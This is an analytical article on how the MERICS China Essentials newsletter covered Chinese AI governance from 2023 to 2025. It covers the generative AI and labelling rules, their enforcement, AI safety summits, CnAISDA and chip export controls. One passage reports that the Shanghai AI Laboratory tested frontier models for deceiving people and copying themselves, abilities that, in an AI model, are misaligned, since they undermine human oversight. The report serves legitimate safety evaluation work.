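# The MERICS China Essentials newsletter on Chinese AI governance, 2023 to 2025

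## What China Essentials is and how an issue is made

*MERICS China Essentials* is a newsletter on Chinese politics, economics, foreign policy and technology. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, publishes it in English and German and sends it free to anyone on its mailing list. MERICS marks the web version of one 2023 issue, *EU Council summit + Export controls + Foreign relations law*, as a ten-minute read. Artificial intelligence shares that space with trade, Taiwan, the property market and human rights, so a change in Chinese AI policy may get anything from a couple of sentences to a page or two.

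### The institute

MERICS is a non-profit company that Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, set up in 2013 and funds. It also offers companies and public bodies memberships that include extra publications and invitations to closed briefings. Its main audience is European officials and firms, and this shapes the AI items. In issue 1/2024, an outlook on the coming year, MERICS called 2024 a watershed for Chinese tech "and bad for European rivals" in the headline of the technology section.

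In March 2021 the Chinese foreign ministry sanctioned MERICS, along with other European organisations and individuals, in retaliation for EU sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The ministry barred the sanctioned individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted the organisations from doing business with China. For a research institute, the obvious harm is to fieldwork. The newsletter is probably less affected, since its AI items draw on published government documents, news reports and specialist blogs.

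The sanctions did no visible harm to the institute's standing in Germany. The German government named MERICS in its China strategy of July 2023. When an interviewer for Table.Media's *Table.Briefing* asked the director, Mikko Huotari, whether this amounted to political backing, he said it might, but that it mattered more that the institute did its homework. Some readers will take the sanctions as proof of independence, and others will suspect that a sanctioned institute judges Beijing harshly. Both views are guesses about motive, and readers can better judge an item by checking it against the documents it cites.

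### One issue taken apart

Issue 10/2023 of MERICS China Essentials, dated 22 June 2023, has nine pages and follows the usual plan. The top story comes after a contents page and covers Chinese premier Li Qiang's visit to Berlin for government consultations. It fills a little over a page of continuous prose and ends with a quotation from a MERICS researcher, labelled "MERICS analysis". The next section, "Metrix", gives a single number with a paragraph of explanation. In this issue the number is 820, the gigawatts of wind and solar capacity that China had installed by the end of April.

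Three shorter topics follow: Chinese media coverage of the Berlin visit, Huawei and ZTE equipment in European 5G networks, and foreign companies separating their Chinese operations from the rest of their business. The issue then has an interview about China's social credit system, where other issues have a profile or a book review. It ends with the "MERICS China Digest", which summarizes six press stories in a few lines each, with the outlet and date. The only mention of AI in the issue is one sentence in the digest about Microsoft's plan to move some of its AI researchers from China to Canada.

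In the issues of 2023 to early 2025, MERICS normally divided each shorter topic into three paragraphs labelled "The facts", "What to watch" and "MERICS analysis". The German edition uses "Die Fakten", "Der Blick nach vorn" (the look ahead) and "MERICS-Analyse". In the 5G topic, for example, "The facts" covers the European Commission's latest warning about two Chinese suppliers and includes the figure that 59 percent of Germany's 5G radio access network uses Chinese parts. "What to watch" covers the countries that already restrict the equipment and the likely next steps. In "MERICS analysis", the researcher Antonia Hmaidi argues that the EU cannot have an effective China strategy without Germany.

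The labels do not fully separate news from opinion. In issue 16/2023, the paragraph headed "What to watch" describes a Chinese diplomatic initiative on AI as "an attempt to present China as a constructive AI actor", which is a judgement outside the paragraph reserved for judgements. News and opinion are even more mixed in the top stories, which never had the first two labels.

By issue 16/2025 (13 November 2025), the shorter topics no longer had the labels "The facts" and "What to watch" either. Each item is now continuous prose, followed by a separate quotation with the researcher's name and title. The change came after issue 2/2025 (30 January 2025), where the topics still have all three labels.

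Most items end with a list headed "Media coverage and sources". The lists vary a lot in quality. For its item on the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, MERICS listed the summit declaration, the Chinese initiative and one Reuters report. The AI story in 16/2025 relies on Reuters, two Chinese media articles and a semiconductor newsletter, and its author notes that official Chinese sources had not confirmed the central news. There are no footnotes, so a reader who wants to know where a particular number comes from has to open every link in the list, and may still not find the source.

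### Frequency, editors and authors

MERICS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the newsletter's rhythm as "bi-weekly" on average. The dated issue numbers point to something slower:

- MERICS's issue 1/2023 came out on 19 January 2023 and issue 10/2023 on 22 June, which makes nine intervals in 154 days, or about 17 days each.
- From 10/2023 to 16/2023, on 9 November, the average interval was 23 days. Four weeks passed between MERICS's issue 15/2023, of 12 October, and the next one.
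- From 2/2025 to 16/2025 there were fourteen intervals in 287 days, or between 20 and 21 days each.

The newsletter appears every two weeks for much of the year, but longer breaks bring the average gap between issues closer to three. An item can therefore appear several weeks after the event it describes.

Claudia Wessling, the institute's director of communications and publications, is managing editor throughout. Freelancers Ellen Thalman and Gerrit Wiesmann edit the texts with MERICS communications staff, including Hannah Seidl and Linda Heyer. The newsletter names researchers beside their quotations. Rebecca Arcesati, who works on technology, digital policy and AI, signed the AI items in issues 16/2023, 2/2025 and 16/2025 as Lead Analyst. Wendy Chang, a Senior Analyst who covers Chinese tech companies and emerging technologies, signed the AI item in 17/2025. Hmaidi, who works on semiconductors,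 signed the chip item in 1/2024. Issue 3/2023 is an early exception. Its analysis of ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals is unsigned, so it has to count as the institute's view.

### The issues with AI items

MERICS titles issues on its website by listing their main items, with the top story first. The web version of issue 2/2025, for example, is titled *DeepSeek + US China policy under Trump + Real estate*. The archive page *Industrial Policy and Technology* lists two 2024 issues in this way, one led by AI competition between the United States and China and the other with the labelling of AI-generated content third. The digest of issue 7/2023 also includes a short notice on draft rules for generative AI.

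The table combines these with the issues already named. It lists only the AI items found and is not a full count. Judging by the issue numbers, MERICS published more than fifty issues in the three years. The item in 1/2024 is about chips and does not mention AI by name, but it is part of the same dispute.

| Issue | Date | Subject | Place in the issue | AI as top story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2023 | mid-February 2023 | ChatGPT and Baidu's planned chatbot | Shorter topic | No |
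| 7/2023 | late April 2023 | Draft rules for generative AI | Press digest | No |
| 10/2023 | 22 June 2023 | Microsoft's AI researchers in China | Press digest | No |
| 16/2023 | 9 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit in Britain | Shorter topic | No |
| 1/2024 | 18 January 2024 | Chips and US export controls | Section of a special issue | No |
| 13/2024 | 29 August 2024 | US-China AI competition | Top story | Yes |
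| 16/2024 | 10 October 2024 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Shorter topic | No |
| 2/2025 | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 model | Top story | Yes |
| 16/2025 | 13 November 2025 | Chinese chips for state-funded data centres | Top story | Yes |
| 17/2025 | 27 November 2025 | AI in the economy and in exports | Section of a special issue | No |

There may well be others. For instance, MERICS's *US-China* archive page lists an issue of 13 February 2025 with an item on "Tech regulations", a title broad enough to include AI.

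### What is not China Essentials

MERICS publishes much of its work on Chinese AI outside the newsletter, often by the same people, so readers can easily credit the newsletter with something that appeared elsewhere. Two sister briefings, *MERICS China Industries* and *MERICS Europe China 360°*, come out about once a month. They are for members, according to MERICS's *Analysis* page. The institute also publishes quarterly trackers, signed comments on single questions, and long reports such as *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, July 2025).

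MERICS also publishes on Chinese AI governance outside China Essentials. On 9 August 2023, shortly before China's rules for generative AI took effect, it published "China's censors back down on generative AI", which its *Digital China* archive page lists as a comment by Arcesati. Issue 12/2023 of China Essentials came out the next day. Its top story was on China's economy, and its topics included floods near Beijing and Italy's expected exit from the Belt and Road Initiative. None of its topics was about the new rules.

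### Basic terms

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. This ability is enough for it to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, and Ernie Bot, from the Chinese search company Baidu, both run on such models. The Chinese rules use the broader term "generative AI", which also covers systems that produce images, audio and video.

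Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A company that keeps the weights private can sell access through its own servers and withdraw that access at will. Once it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Newsletters and companies tend to call such models "open source", but MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes "open weight" as more accurate. The training data usually stay private, so outsiders can use these models but cannot rebuild them.

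Export controls are rules that bar companies from shipping certain goods and technologies to certain countries or customers without a licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides what the US controls cover and can refuse a licence. In AI, they mainly cover the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large models, and the machines that make those chips. The US company Nvidia designs most of the chips. In January 2025 the bureau issued a rule that extended the controls to the weights of some unpublished models.

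The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the national internet regulator and oversees online content, data and cybersecurity. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* says the CAC is the leading authority on generative AI and works through piecemeal regulations. In 2023 the Chinese government also planned a comprehensive AI law, which would need to go through the national legislature. The CAC can act much faster by issuing departmental rules, which rank below laws but still bind companies.

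The first such rules for generative AI illustrate the procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April 2023. According to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, the public could comment until 10 May. A draft has no legal force, but companies learn from it what the regulator wants. A CAC meeting approved the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed. Six other government bodies, including the ministries of education and public security, also signed the measures. They were published as a numbered order in July and took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft.

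The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the draft with the final version in *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) and found that the final version toned down a number of the obligations on providers. It therefore matters whether a short news item describes a draft or a final text. In the German edition of 7/2023, the digest ran a headline saying that China had published rules for artificial intelligence, and explained in the sentence below that this was a draft. Some of the draft's obligations never became binding in that form.

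## Rules for generative AI and the labelling of its output

The CAC's April 2023 draft rules, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, made AI providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data and their models' output. Companies had little hope of guaranteeing this accuracy. Huang and Curl noted in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations* that earlier CAC rules had focused on harmful outputs that threatened national security, while the new draft also required models to be "accurate and true". Language models have no built-in check on truth, so an official who applied the clause literally could have shut down any chatbot in the country.

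The Interim Measures of July 2023 are milder than the draft. They cover only services offered to the public in China, not research or the tools that organisations use internally. Companies no longer have to guarantee that their training data are true, only to take adequate steps to improve them. The measures also drop the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about 13,800 dollars). Teng (2023) reported for the news agency AFP that offenders now faced a warning or a suspension, and heavier punishment only if they had broken an actual law. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to a new principle in the text, that development and security are equally important.

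The narrower scope probably matters most. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, it reflects an expectation that organisations will use generative AI widely in-house, and that regulating those uses like public chatbots would only slow adoption. The exemption depends on who uses the model, not the field. A hospital can run a diagnostic model for its own doctors without falling under the measures, but they do apply to a company that offers the same model to patients through an app.

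Companies that serve the public must train on lawfully obtained data, protect the personal information that users type in, keep banned content out of the answers and label generated images and video. If a service could shape public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These duties can apply even to firms that train no models. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, describes a company in Jiangsu whose two websites passed users' questions to other firms' models. The local regulator gave it a warning for skipping the security assessment.

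No China Essentials item on the final rules is known, so MERICS's view of them has to be taken from its August 2023 comment, *China’s censors back down on generative AI*. The Diplomat published the comment first and names Vincent Brussee as Arcesati's co-author. Arcesati and Brussee counted the measures among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. They argued that the regulator had to give way because, almost for the first time, it was working in a field of intense geopolitical competition, and US export controls were already making it hard for Chinese firms to get chips. They also expected the rules to leave the industry room to grow, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 proved them right.

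### Issue 16/2024 on the draft labelling measures

The CAC released the draft labelling measures on 14 September 2024, together with a draft national standard on how to apply the labels, as the law firm CMS noted in *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*. MERICS gave the measures their own item 26 days later in issue 16/2024, whose web title begins *EU-China EV row + China’s stock market rally wilts*. The item lists two sources, the Chinese text of the draft and a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

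In the headline, MERICS asked "A policy model for the West?" and wrote that China "mandates" clear labels, although the text was still out for comment. Under "The facts", it called the draft another step in China's "nimble stepwise regulation of AI" and a possible blueprint for Europe and the US, which it described as seeking broad, overarching rules. In the outlook paragraph, it said Western governments move more slowly because they try to involve a wider range of public and private interests.

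Wendy Chang's signed assessment is more cautious than the headline. She attributed the quick pace partly to the state's tight control of the internet and information. She also thought that small, separate rules had let Chinese regulators keep up with the technology, and that the labelling rules might prove "a useful experiment for other countries to observe and learn from".

The United States does not fit this contrast well. It had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2024 and has none now. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a patchwork of executive orders, voluntary frameworks and state laws. The point about consultation also needs qualifying, because Arcesati and Brussee had credited public comments and industry concerns with softening the 2023 rules. The CAC does listen to outsiders, though its consultations last only a few weeks.

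### One video from generator to platform

The draft and the final measures use the same two kinds of label. An explicit label can be seen or heard, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information in the file header that software reads but viewers normally don't see. The article numbers below follow the final text, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

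Suppose that someone asks a video generator for a clip of a flooded city and then posts it on a video platform.

The company that provides a video generator must put a clear notice on the video's opening screen or around the player (Article 4). It may add further notices in the middle and at the end. If the user downloads the video, the file must include the visible notice. The metadata must also contain the type of content, the company's name or code, and a reference number for the video (Article 5). The measures encourage digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture, but do not require them.

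The user can ask for a copy without the visible notice. The company may provide one if its service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and the company must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months (Article 9). Anyone who posts the clip must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function (Article 10).

The platform then checks the upload and adds a notice of its own, worded according to what it finds (Article 6):

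| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that mark the clip as AI-generated | The clip is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the user | The clip may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The clip is suspected of being AI-generated |

In each case the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* describes the same three grades in the draft.

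The rules are weakest in the case in the last row. A screen recording of the clip is a new file, so it lacks the original metadata. If the uploader has also cropped out the notice and declares nothing, the platform has to judge from the footage alone whether it is AI-generated. Article 10 prohibits maliciously removing labels and supplying tools to do so, but people trying to deceive others with a fake flood video are the least likely to obey it.

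MERICS's summary of this text is broadly right but imprecise in two places. MERICS wrote that all forms of generated content need labels. The rules do cover all these media and require labels in the metadata, but providers only have to add visible labels where content could confuse or mislead the public, as the law blog Inside Privacy explained in *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content*. MERICS also wrote that video sites are responsible for "ensuring" that uploads comply. The rules require platforms to check files, add notices and give users the means to label, but not to guarantee compliance.

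### Whether a label identifies the creator

A more serious problem is the statement in issue 16/2024 that labels must associate content "with the identity of the creator". This is wrong unless "creator" means the company that runs the generator, and most readers will take it to mean the person who made the clip. Article 5 requires the name or code of the company, which it calls the service provider, and does not list the user. The draft was no different on this point. According to Conventus Law, its metadata label could include the content's attributes and the service provider's name.

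The authorities may well be able to find the person behind an AI-generated clip, but they need the company's records to do it. An ordinary viewer or a foreign platform cannot identify the person from the label. An investigator can take the reference number in the file to the company named there and ask whose account produced the clip. As Huang and Curl pointed out, China's earlier rules on deep synthesis, the official term for AI-made or AI-altered media, already had detailed provisions on registering users' identities. Geopolitechs' *China’s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, as saying that the measures create conditions for tracing content further.

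### From the final text to enforcement

The CAC and three other bodies issued the final measures in March 2025, six months after the draft, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *China’s top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025) reported that Douyin, WeChat and other large platforms introduced labelling functions that day.

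Enforcement began within three months and has since reached both small services and very large ones:

- In November 2025 the CAC issued warnings and correction orders over missing labels and had apps removed from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.
- In February 2026 the authorities announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The figures are in TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).
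- On 28 April 2026 the CAC ordered ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, to fix labelling on three services: Jianying, Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng AI. It also penalised those responsible, Reuters reported, but gave no details of the penalties.
- In September 2026 the CAC published the case of a chatbot and image service in Sichuan, run inside WeChat, that had neither visible nor metadata labels. The regulator took it offline, HexCode wrote.

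*China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives larger figures of 5.61 million removed items and 49,000 accounts. These figures cover more than missing labels, because the campaign also targeted false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

All of these figures are the regulator's counts of penalties. They do not measure what share of AI-made videos on Douyin carries a label, or whether that share is rising. More penalties could mean worse compliance or simply more inspections. The ByteDance case is the most informative because the company had every means to comply, yet its own generator still did not fully comply almost eight months after the start date.

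### The European duty

The EU had passed its own labelling requirement, Article 50 of the AI Act, before the CAC published its draft. The Act entered into force in August 2024, two months before MERICS suggested China's rules as a blueprint for Europe. Issue 16/2024 does not mention the EU requirement.

China was nonetheless faster in practice, since Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, eleven months after the Chinese measures. It requires companies to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. According to Mills, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, so there is no European record yet to compare with the Chinese one. The main difference in design is the role of platforms. Chinese platforms must check every upload, while Article 50 binds those who supply and use AI systems and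 requires no such check. This check is the obvious part of the Chinese system for European regulators to study.

### Does piecemeal regulation work?

The case for small, separate rules has become stronger since 2024 in one respect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators kept adding rules for single problems. Since July 2026, for example, providers of AI companions have had to tell users they are not talking to a human, and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. Since September, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas, very short serials for phones, have had to label every episode, according to HKCNA's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

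As separate rules accumulate, a small company has to work out for itself which of several overlapping texts apply to it. In the ByteDance case, the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling measures together, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

Speed is also a poor measure of how well rules protect people. The legal scholar Angela Zhang told AFP in 2023 that Chinese legislation was stricter than American law and laxer than European law. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argued that China's AI rules, including the Interim Measures, offer the public little protection and that the state really uses them to signal to industry that it wants growth. She expected this leniency to help Chinese firms in the short run, but saw a risk that regulation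 would come too late to prevent accidents.

The fine dropped in 2023 supports Zhang's reading, and so does Article 13 of the labelling measures, which sets no penalty and refers officials to other laws. The measures also give people cheated by an unlabelled fake no claim to compensation. Arcesati and Brussee saw more protection in Chinese regulation than Zhang did, and pointed to how it addresses scams, AI-written drug prescriptions and addiction among minors. The rules on AI companions support their view. Zhang's claim describes 2023 well, but it looks too sweeping for 2026, when an amended Cybersecurity Law has raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan.

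Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan offer a way to reconcile the two pictures in their study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which describes Chinese AI policy as swinging between control and growth. Leaders tighten control when they feel confident about the economy and China's technology, and loosen it when they fear falling behind. The retreat of 2023, after ChatGPT and the chip controls, fits this pattern well. The stricter enforcement after DeepSeek's success also fits, but one swing back is weak evidence, and the CAC still presents its campaigns as compatible with developing the industry.

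If Singer and Sheehan are right, the nimbleness that MERICS praised also makes Chinese rules less predictable. Regulators can soften a rule within a few months of issuing it, as the CAC did between April and July 2023. A foreign government that copies the text of a Chinese rule cannot tell from it how strictly officials will apply it next year.

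## AI safety bodies and international summits

Between October 2023 and July 2025, China launched an initiative and an action plan on global AI governance, signed two summit declarations and held one round of talks on AI risk with the United States. China's domestic rules deal mostly with the content that chatbots and image generators show the public, whereas the summits began out of concern that the most capable models could cause severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. MERICS China Essentials covered these events unevenly.

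### Xi's initiative and the Bletchley summit

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The initiative, a short statement of principles, calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, a greater say for developing countries and discussions on a governance body within the United Nations. It also opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. The US government had tightened its chip export controls the day before the announcement.

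Two weeks later China took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed the Bletchley Declaration. *AI Safety in China #4*, from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, noted that the signatories resolved to support an international research network on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models. The declaration does not oblige anyone to test a model or report an accident.

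MERICS covered the initiative and the summit in a single item in issue 16/2023, the first issue after Xi's speech. The item is accurate apart from small errors. MERICS counted China, the US and 27 other countries as signatories, but one of the 29 was the European Union. It also named the CAC as the body that released the initiative. The CAC did publish the text, but Xi announced the initiative himself, which is a better sign of its importance in Beijing.

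The item is most useful on the rivalry between Chinese ministries. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation to Bletchley, but his ministry does not audit algorithms or test and certify models, so other agencies would have had to keep any promise he made there. In the signed analysis, Arcesati wrote that all countries had an interest in containing the risks of powerful models, but that Britain had settled for the lowest common denominator to get very different governments to take part. She advised observers to "lower their expectations" of the US and China working together on AI safety.

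### Geneva and Seoul

The two governments met on AI six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies that took part, this time including agencies that regulate AI, such as the CAC and the industry ministry. But China's co-chair was a diplomat, Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Beijing seems to have treated the talks more as part of its relations with Washington than as a technical exchange.

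The Geneva talks produced very little. Geopolitechs, which published the Chinese readout, saw very limited consensus and no agreement, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that the talks had brought no meaningful progress. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Concordia AI found that the two sides held no formal talks on AI risk between Geneva and their 2026 agreement to restart them, so Arcesati's low expectations of 2023 were right for more than two years. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the aim of the new talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which is narrower than the Geneva agenda of AI risk and safety.

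China played a smaller part in the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 than it had at Bletchley, and it did not sign the ministers' statement. ICAS (2024), the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, wrote that the US State Department had blocked China from taking part. That is hard to reconcile with South Korea's announcement that a Chinese representative would attend the ministers' meeting, and at most it could explain China's absence from the leaders' session. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul.

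Neither issue 8/2024 (16 May 2024) nor issue 9/2024 (30 May 2024) has an item on Geneva or Seoul. The only news about Chinese AI companies in issue 8/2024 is a digest entry on Alibaba's investments in start-ups.

### Paris and a Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

France held the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a marked shift from safety to the adoption of AI. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special envoy, a much higher rank than at Bletchley, and was among more than 60 countries that signed a non-binding declaration, according to Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025). The US and Britain did not sign.

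MERICS gave the Paris summit one sentence in the press digest of issue 3/2025, two days after it ended, summarising a Reuters report on Zhang's offer to share Chinese achievements in AI. It included no analysis, and the next issue, *US-Russia thaw + US-China investments + Beijing woos the private sector*, had nothing more on the summit. Neither issue mentioned the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was probably the most important Chinese news from Paris for anyone working on AI safety.

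Several Chinese AI safety research institutions set up CnAISDA and announced it at the time of the summit. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as China's response to the American and British AI safety institutes, which had formed an international network with eight other members, not including China, in November 2024. Before CnAISDA, a foreign institute that wanted to compare testing methods with a Chinese partner could approach various ministries, universities and laboratories, but none was the obvious contact.

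CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Its Chinese name is closer to "China AI development and safety research network". That name puts development first and is more accurate than the English one, which suggests a single organisation.

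A network of this kind can represent Chinese researchers abroad, organise meetings and advise officials. It is harder for it to test models on the government's behalf, which is the main job of a state institute. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has its own staff and budget. Developers have let it examine models before release. Its staff can check, for example, whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and then report to the developer and to ministers. The developers cooperate voluntarily, so the British institute cannot block a release either, but it is clear which body is responsible for the findings.

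CnAISDA's members can run the same tests, but each has its own funders and research agenda. If Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory disagreed about how dangerous a model was, outsiders would not know which result the Chinese government accepted. The CAC, rather than CnAISDA, has the power to hold back a public chatbot, which it exercises through the security assessments under the Interim Measures.

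One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done safety work of its own. The state-backed institute, founded in 2020, builds the Intern family of open-weight models and studies their safety. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with "red lines" for unacceptable dangers and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested recent models for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people and copying themselves, and found none that crossed a red line. This is much like the work of a state safety institute, but the laboratory is also a developer, and no company had to act on the results.

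### The Shanghai conference and issue 12/2025

China holds its own summit, the World AI Conference (WAIC), in Shanghai every July. Premier Li Qiang opened it on 26 July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in the city. TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization, headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025) lists the organization's aims as stronger global governance, help for the Global South and a smaller digital divide. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Much of the plan is about access to AI, infrastructure, data and training for developing countries, but it also proposes testing for risks and sharing information about threats. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described the safety proposals as detailed but their implementation as unclear.

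MERICS published issue 11/2025 on 11 July, before the conference, and then took a summer break of almost eight weeks. The next issue, published online as *China-India relations + Exporting Chinese AI + Economic involution*, discusses the action plan together with the State Council's "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the Chinese economy. In the German edition, MERICS describes the plan as digital foreign policy. It says that by supplying infrastructure, technology and training, Beijing secures the market position of companies such as Huawei and builds support in international forums for state-led governance and Communist Party norms.

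In a signed analysis, Arcesati warned democracies that if they do nothing, whole countries could come to depend on Chinese AI infrastructure, as some already do on Chinese telecoms equipment. She argued that many governments want safe and affordable AI that works for them, and not only for large US companies.

The argument is plausible, because cheap Huawei equipment adapted to local needs has already found many buyers, but it is a forecast. The item gives no export figures for AI, names no country that has chosen a Chinese system, and cites only the two Chinese government documents.

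The German text also gets the timing wrong. It puts the White House's AI Action Plan a few weeks before the Chinese plan, but the two came out three days apart, on 23 and 26 July, so Beijing is very unlikely to have rewritten its text in response. The German headline describes democracies as waiting while China exports, which fits Europe better than the US. The White House plan may not have addressed the Global South's role in AI, as MERICS wrote, but it promised to export complete American AI systems to allies and partners.

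More importantly, the item omitted the plan's safety proposals and the cooperation organization that Li proposed on the same day. MERICS judged that the plan contained little that was new, but the organization was new. Readers of the item would think the plan was mainly an export strategy with some diplomacy.

### Concern about risk or a bid for influence

Outside observers mostly explain China's summit diplomacy in one of two ways. Chinese leaders may be worried about what advanced AI could do and want other countries' help in controlling it, or they may be using safety as a respectable way to gain standing, customers and an argument against US chip controls.

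The best evidence of concern about AI risks comes from inside China. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned at the Shanghai conference that humans could lose control of systems that improve themselves. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank spoke about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These reports come from Concordia AI, which held its own safety forum at the conference and has an interest in showing that Chinese institutions take the subject seriously. Even so, Zheng had no need to raise loss of control if the aim was only to sell Huawei servers.

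The case for influence rests mainly on official texts and their timing. Xi presented the 2023 initiative to Belt and Road partners, one day after the new chip controls. According to Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, a CAC official at a later briefing attacked the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and called common development a prerequisite for common governance. The implication was that countries that want China's cooperation on rules should first stop withholding chips. China's courtship of developing countries has also produced results. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, with more than 140 co-sponsors.

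The "Metrix" figure in issue 12/2025 was four, the number of global initiatives Xi had launched since 2021 to build an alternative to a US-dominated order. The newest, on global governance, calls for clear rules on AI, cyberspace and outer space, among other things. The 2023 AI initiative is not one of the four.

A desire for influence explains the leaders' diplomacy better than worry about AI safety does. Chinese officials keep tying cooperation on safety to access to technology. None of the declarations China signed obliges it to let foreigners examine a model, though this proves little by itself because no other signatory accepted such a duty either. Worry about safety is clearer among scientists and at places like the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and some of it has reached the leadership.

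Another broad declaration would give Beijing recognition without requiring anything of it. Direct contact between testing bodies on a narrow question, such as how to measure how much a model could help someone build biological weapons, would have a better chance of reaching the people who are worried. It would also carry risks, because a good test for a dangerous ability can show a developer how to improve that ability. Arcesati's 2023 analysis left room for such contact, since she thought other governments had an interest in understanding China's regulation and its large models, but by September 2025 the newsletter's item was almost entirely about influence.

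### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal fits both explanations, because an organisation based in Shanghai could run joint safety tests or promote Chinese technology. Concordia AI noted that the details and timetable were still vague in July 2025. Xi, who had backed the 2023 initiative from the start, also backed Li's proposal that November at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, where he again presented AI as a public good for all countries.

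A separate organisation fits less easily with China's position on the United Nations. In its 2023 initiative, China supported a governance body within the UN framework, where the US has a seat. A separate one would let China choose the founding members and strongly influence the agenda and budget. This may not matter much to a government that mainly wants affordable models and trained engineers. Governments that want to reduce severe risks would have more reason to hesitate, since an agreement without the US would leave out the country with the most capable models.

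## US export controls, DeepSeek and Chinese chips

The three top stories on AI are all about competition between China and the United States. MERICS wrote first about American plans to restrict AI models, then about DeepSeek, and finally about China's attempt to do without American chips.

### Issue 13/2024: export controls on models

MERICS's *US-China AI competition + Deng Xiaoping's 120th birthday + South China Sea* is the web version of issue 13/2024 (29 August 2024). Its top story opens with two essays from July 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted a US-led group of democracies to keep control of the most advanced AI, and accepted some security restrictions for that purpose. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for publishing models because he expected Chinese actors to exploit American models anyway and saw openness as the main US advantage over China.

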